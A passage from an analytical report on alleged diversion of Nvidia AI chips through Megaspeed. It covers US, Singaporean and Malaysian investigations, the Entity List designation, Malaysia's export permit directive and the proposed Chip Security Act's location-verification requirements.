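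On 24 June 2025 BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed, a visit to see whether exported goods are where, and with whom, the exporter declared them to be. They also interviewed Huang, then the chief executive. Neither the US nor the Singapore government has published what the agents found.

Singapore says the servers it was investigating went through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the local market. If the check took place at Megaspeed's Singapore office, the agents could read documents and question Huang but could not count machines in Johor. A newspaper visit to the office in October 2025 found no signs of activity.

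In a statement of 23 December 2025 responding to a Bloomberg report, Megaspeed said BIS, MITI and Nvidia had all inspected or reviewed it over six months and had "confirmed" there was no evidence of illicit transfers. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) also quotes Nvidia as saying the diversion claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". MITI has since denied clearing the company, and the US investigation was still open when Megaspeed made its statement.

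Nvidia's account is also hard to reconcile with its decision to stop selling to Megaspeed, unless that decision was only a precaution. The decision may not have cut off the supply. Speedmatrix's $804 million order for GB300 units from Aivres is dated July 2025, the month after Nvidia put Speedmatrix's parent on the "no sell" list. Delivery is unconfirmed, but the order shows how a company that Nvidia will not serve can still try to buy through a server maker. When Reuters asked about Aivres in December 2026, Nvidia said it was completing its due diligence on the company and did not plan to sell to it. Nvidia also said it was cooperating with congressional investigations.

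After the June check, the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). US prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed by late November 2026. The controversy around the company had led Jensen Huang to step down as Nvidia's chief executive for 11 days that month.

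Megaspeed says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business". On 15 November it told the Associated Press that press claims lacked verifiable evidence and that it had hired outside lawyers to investigate (*Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe*, 2026). It also said that Huang left on 30 August 2025.

### The Entity Listing

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, the US list of parties that may not receive US-controlled goods without a licence. The restriction covers every item under US export rules, not just AI chips, and also applies to re-exports and transfers within a country. BIS will refuse licence applications by default.

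BIS's stated reason for listing Megaspeed and six other companies is a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). BIS did not find that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, though some press accounts treated the listing as such a finding. The rule describes no particular diversion and names no recipient. A committee of US departments can list a company on reasonable cause to believe that it poses a significant risk, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

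Accounts also differ on how many of the seven are Malaysian. BIS placed them under these headings:

- **Malaysia:** Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International
- **Singapore:** Megaspeed International, Apex Enterprise Solutions and Swiftdata
- **Thailand:** Megaspeed (Thailand)

MITI counts only Speedmatrix and MSFusion as Malaysian. The ministry says PT Megaspeed International, Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, neither operates nor rents a data centre in Malaysia. BIS seems to have linked the subsidiary to Malaysia by its addresses. A table in 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026), a Japanese news report, shows that BIS lists PT Megaspeed at the same three Malaysian addresses as Speedmatrix, including a unit in a Johor shopping complex next door to one used by MSFusion. The shared addresses suggest a connection between the companies, but BIS does not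 say who owns them or what part each company played.

### What Singapore concluded

Singapore had been separately investigating Megaspeed over possible false declarations about the purchase of servers since February 2025, the month of the raids that led to the Aperia prosecution. The government gave its fullest account on 12 November 2026, in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The ministry says the government learned of US interest in the company only on the day of the June 2025 check. Police interviewed Huang the same day and impounded her passport.

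In February 2026 police and prosecutors found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but concluded that she had knowingly given police inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. Police gave her a stern warning, returned her passport on 26 February and barred her from re-entering Singapore. The decision covers only Huang and only possible offences under Singapore law. Police are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

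The government attributes part of the difficulty to a lack of help from abroad. To find out whether the servers had been sent on from Malaysia, contrary to what the companies had declared, police needed records from the countries where the servers started and ended up. The ministry said Super Micro provided "limited cooperation". Singapore raised this with US authorities on 7 July 2025 and repeated the request several times from September, but received little. A supplier's records could show what a buyer had said about the end user and which machines it had received, so the missing records may well have affected the decision on Huang.

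The US joint statement, issued five days later, mentioned that Singapore law enforcement had taken part in the end-use check but did not answer the complaint about Super Micro. On 24 November Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that discussions with the US were continuing, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

### Malaysia's inquiry and the landlords

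Malaysia is best placed to establish whether the servers stayed in the country. On 13 November 2026 MITI said that it was working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed and Speedmatrix had re-exported any of the chips they had brought in, and whether they had complied with Malaysian law. It said its earlier visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine monitoring. Malaysia has required permits to export such chips only since July 2025, so for earlier shipments the ministry has no permit applications to check, and customs officers must rely on what the exporter declared.

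After the US listing, the Malaysian Investment Development Authority prepared to advise every data-centre operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies. Operators must also check whether their customers have Chinese owners, including indirect ones, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's remote-access rule, which took effect on 19 November.

DayOne began telling its lenders on 24 November that it was cutting ties with Speedmatrix, a decision that Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) attributes to the blacklisting. It plans to end the relationship within 90 days, and Faisal describes it as the second landlord to do so. Any servers that Speedmatrix keeps in DayOne's halls will then have to be moved. Unless inspectors record the serial numbers before the servers are unplugged, the evictions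 could make it harder to establish which chips had been in Johor all along.

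## US pressure and the two governments' responses

Since January 2025, Washington has pressed both governments to watch the trade in AI chips more closely. Malaysia responded with an export permit that is narrower than its announcement suggested, and Singapore has relied on fraud prosecutions.

### What Washington asked for

In late January 2025, days after DeepSeek's model shook the stock market, the leaders of the House select committee on China wrote to the White House national security adviser. Republican chairman John Moolenaar and leading Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi argued that countries like Singapore should face strict licensing requirements unless they cracked down on transshipment to China.

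The Bureau of Industry and Security had already published a rule that would have limited both countries' chip imports. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have let 18 close allies buy chips with few restrictions and shut out China almost completely. Singapore and Malaysia were in the large group in between, where each country could have imported 790 million points of total processing performance from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, plus separate allowances for small orders and approved data-centre operators. An H200 counts the same as an H100, so Speedmatrix's orders for those two chips, about 52,000 in all, would have used up Malaysia's three-year allocation.

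According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), exporters had 120 days from publication to comply, which gave them until 15 May. BIS announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule, so the caps never applied.

Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then the trade minister, told the Financial Times in March 2025 that the US also wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips and make sure that the servers reached the right data centres. In early July, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule restricting AI chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand. BIS never issued that draft, but Malaysia announced its own permit requirement within two weeks of the report. The US introduced licensing for both countries 16 months later, in the November 2026 rule.

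Malaysia made a broader promise in its trade agreement with the US, signed on 26 October 2025, to align with US export controls and keep its companies from undermining them. The agreement was to take effect only after the two governments notified each other that they had completed their domestic procedures, and it is unclear whether the export-control terms have ever been in force.

Four days after the signing, the Republican senator Tom Cotton (2025) wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about smuggling through Malaysia, which he called "a high-risk transshipment point". He credited Malaysian officials with starting to crack down and mostly proposed ways to help them. He suggested that US agencies could advise Malaysia on identifying the real owners of its new data-centre companies, and that chips with anti-diversion software could get faster customs clearance.

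In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. If Washington decides that Singapore and Malaysia are not doing enough to stop it, they could face import restrictions, further licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system.

By then, the US Commerce Department was itself under criticism. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the department as rushing to look tough after reports that it had deliberately ignored smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) discloses that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data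 centres*, Stan (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, had never seen that happen with a BIS rule before. The details may still change, since BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

### The Chip Security Act

A bipartisan group including Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the House on 15 May 2025. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported AI chips carry, or come with, a "chip security mechanism" to detect diversion.

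The department could choose the mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips as options. The location signals would be the toughest of these.

Avellar and Grunewald explain how such signals can work. A trusted "landmark" server sends a message to the chip, which proves its identity in its reply, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of it, so it could be in Johor but not in Shanghai. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer.

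Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and cheap, but it offers little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. It also locates a chip without identifying its user. In the Megaspeed case, it could have shown whether the servers were running in Johor, but not whether Alibaba was renting them.

Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, which gives smugglers time to prepare. The Super Micro indictment supports this objection. Prosecutors allege that the defendants used non-working replicas with manufacturers' labels and serial numbers to stand in for servers already shipped to China, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

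The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Foster has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Avellar and Grunewald also think location checks could be working within about a year. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

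The bill had broad support but was not yet law in early December 2026. A week after the Super Micro indictment, the House committee approved it 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed adding a set of chip bills to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

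### Malaysia's permit rule

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) that all three activities now required a Strategic Trade Permit for these chips. Directive No. 1/2025, the legal text behind the announcement, is narrower in scope.

MITI issued the directive under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010. This is a "catch-all" clause for goods that are not on Malaysia's Strategic Items List but that somebody might use for a "restricted activity". The Act defines that as work on weapons of mass destruction or the missiles and other systems that deliver them, or dealings with anyone engaged in such work. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a law firm's guide, sets out what an exporter has to do:

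1. Check whether the product meets the specifications in the directive's annex, which covers advanced chips and the computers that contain them.
2. Consider whether there are reasonable grounds to suspect a restricted activity. If there are none, the duty to notify does not seem to apply.
3. If there are, send an assessment form to MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before the goods leave.
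4. Wait for the secretariat's decision and, if it approves the shipment, obtain a permit.

The annex largely copies the US performance thresholds, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, so it covers the chips that Washington wants to control. It exempts chips below 4,800 points of total processing performance if they are not designed or marketed for data centres. The directive applies to chips from any country, although the announcement mentioned only US-origin chips.

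Someone who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both. A company faces a fine of up to RM20 million, or about US$5 million. That is less than 1% of the value of Speedmatrix's $547 million order for H200 servers, although each shipment could be a separate offence. The maximum penalties are halved for those who break the rule unknowingly.

The second step is the main weakness. A company that sends a Chinese internet firm servers for running a chatbot could argue that it had no reason to suspect a link to weapons, and so nothing to report. Both law firms doubt that the directive clearly covers such a sale.

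BIS justifies its controls partly by arguing that AI trained on these chips could help develop weapons of mass destruction. If MITI accepted that argument, it could read the clause more broadly and treat almost any large shipment to China as suspicious, but a criminal court might want more specific evidence about the customer.

When the permit applies, the exporter must include a re-export licence from the country where the chips originated. A company wanting to send US chips from Johor to Shanghai would first need a US licence, and BIS reviews such applications with a presumption of denial. Malaysia thus enforces a US decision without writing US law into its own. However, exporters who follow the law would already have needed the US licence, and smugglers would not apply for either document.

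The directive covers only exports, transshipment and transit, not imports, server sales between companies within Malaysia, or remote use. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, adds that Malaysian data centres do not have to disclose their end users. If Speedmatrix rented its chips in Johor to Alibaba, as the New York Times reported, the permit rule would not have prevented the rental.

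### Enforcement in Malaysia since July 2025

No prosecutions under the directive are known, and no figures for permits sought or refused are public. MITI called the measure a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to the Strategic Items List, but it has apparently not added them. Listing them would remove the directive's main weakness, because listed goods need a permit whatever their intended use. Baker McKenzie advises exporters to also check the existing list, since some equipment may already be on it.

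Malaysia's investigation of Megaspeed also started late. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later, his ministry, MITI, said it and customs were checking for re-exports. A deputy minister then told parliament about a review of AI chip shipments, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026).

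Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim also said on 13 November that neither Singapore nor the US had made a formal request on the matter. But Singapore's home affairs minister had said in March 2025 that he had asked Malaysia for information about servers sent there. Both statements could be true, because the earlier request concerned the Aperia case and may have been informal. Even so, Malaysia had known for 20 months that Singapore wanted to trace AI servers on Malaysian territory.

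On 1 December Johari told parliament that his officials could not enforce the new US rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". He had asked Washington for a list of the importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

The request is reasonable, because exporters must file details of each shipment with the US government before it leaves the US, and BIS can see those filings. But the filings would not show servers shipped to Malaysia from factories in Taiwan, or sales between companies after arrival. Malaysia could also collect the names itself by requiring permits or registration for imported AI chips.

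### Singapore's different course

Singapore's main response is the Aperia prosecution, and it has not introduced a permit like Malaysia's. Malaysia has no comparable case, although the Singapore courts have not convicted anyone.

Prosecutors can bring a false representation case only if someone lied about the end user. If the supplier never asks who the end user is, or the buyer names the real one, they have no such case, wherever the servers end up. Police also depend on foreign records, as in the Megaspeed inquiry.

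On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS released its rule, two ministries repeated that Singapore does not condone companies using it to evade other countries' export controls. According to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), they were also in discussions with Washington about how Singapore companies could get "trusted access" to chips. Singapore is thus seeking favourable treatment under the US rules without agreeing to enforce them.

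Singapore has a practical reason for this position. It is a port that trades with both the US and China, and enforcing one country's unilateral controls would make it harder to refuse another's. But its companies now need US licences anyway, and how easily they get them may depend on how much Washington trusts Singapore's enforcement.

### The arguments over enforcement and cost

US critics have good grounds for calling Malaysia's enforcement weak, given the lack of known prosecutions and the late start on Megaspeed, but the same criticism applies to Washington. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and reliant on outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for 2027 would fully solve the problem. Singapore also says it got little US help with Super Micro's records.

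Anwar told parliament that Malaysia would enforce export laws to protect its RM233 billion semiconductor trade with the US, but would not agree to conditions that kept Chinese companies from investing in the country. The November 2026 rule restricts what many of those companies would want to do in Malaysia, though it does not ban their investment. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

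Nvidia already bars its cloud partners from selling more than 49% of their services to Chinese customers, which would be 4,900 chips for a data centre with 10,000 H200s. Under the US rule, the same operator needs a licence once its Chinese customers use more than about 760 chips.

Data centres made up 43.9% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4% in 2021. Bankers told Teoh that about half of financing deals for new centres had stalled and could be delayed for up to six months. Johari was still asking Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The exemption for US-owned companies may also put local operators at a disadvantage, a concern that The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries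 due Nov 19* (2026) raises about Thailand.

Regulation accounts for only part of this cost. The bankers spoke three days before BIS released the rule, when they expected new controls but were also reacting to the Megaspeed scandal. YTL Power had lost an eighth of its market value that week as investors tried to work out how much it depended on Megaspeed. One investment banker said that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you". Fear of a US investigation may now deter Malaysian companies more than Malaysia's own penalties do.
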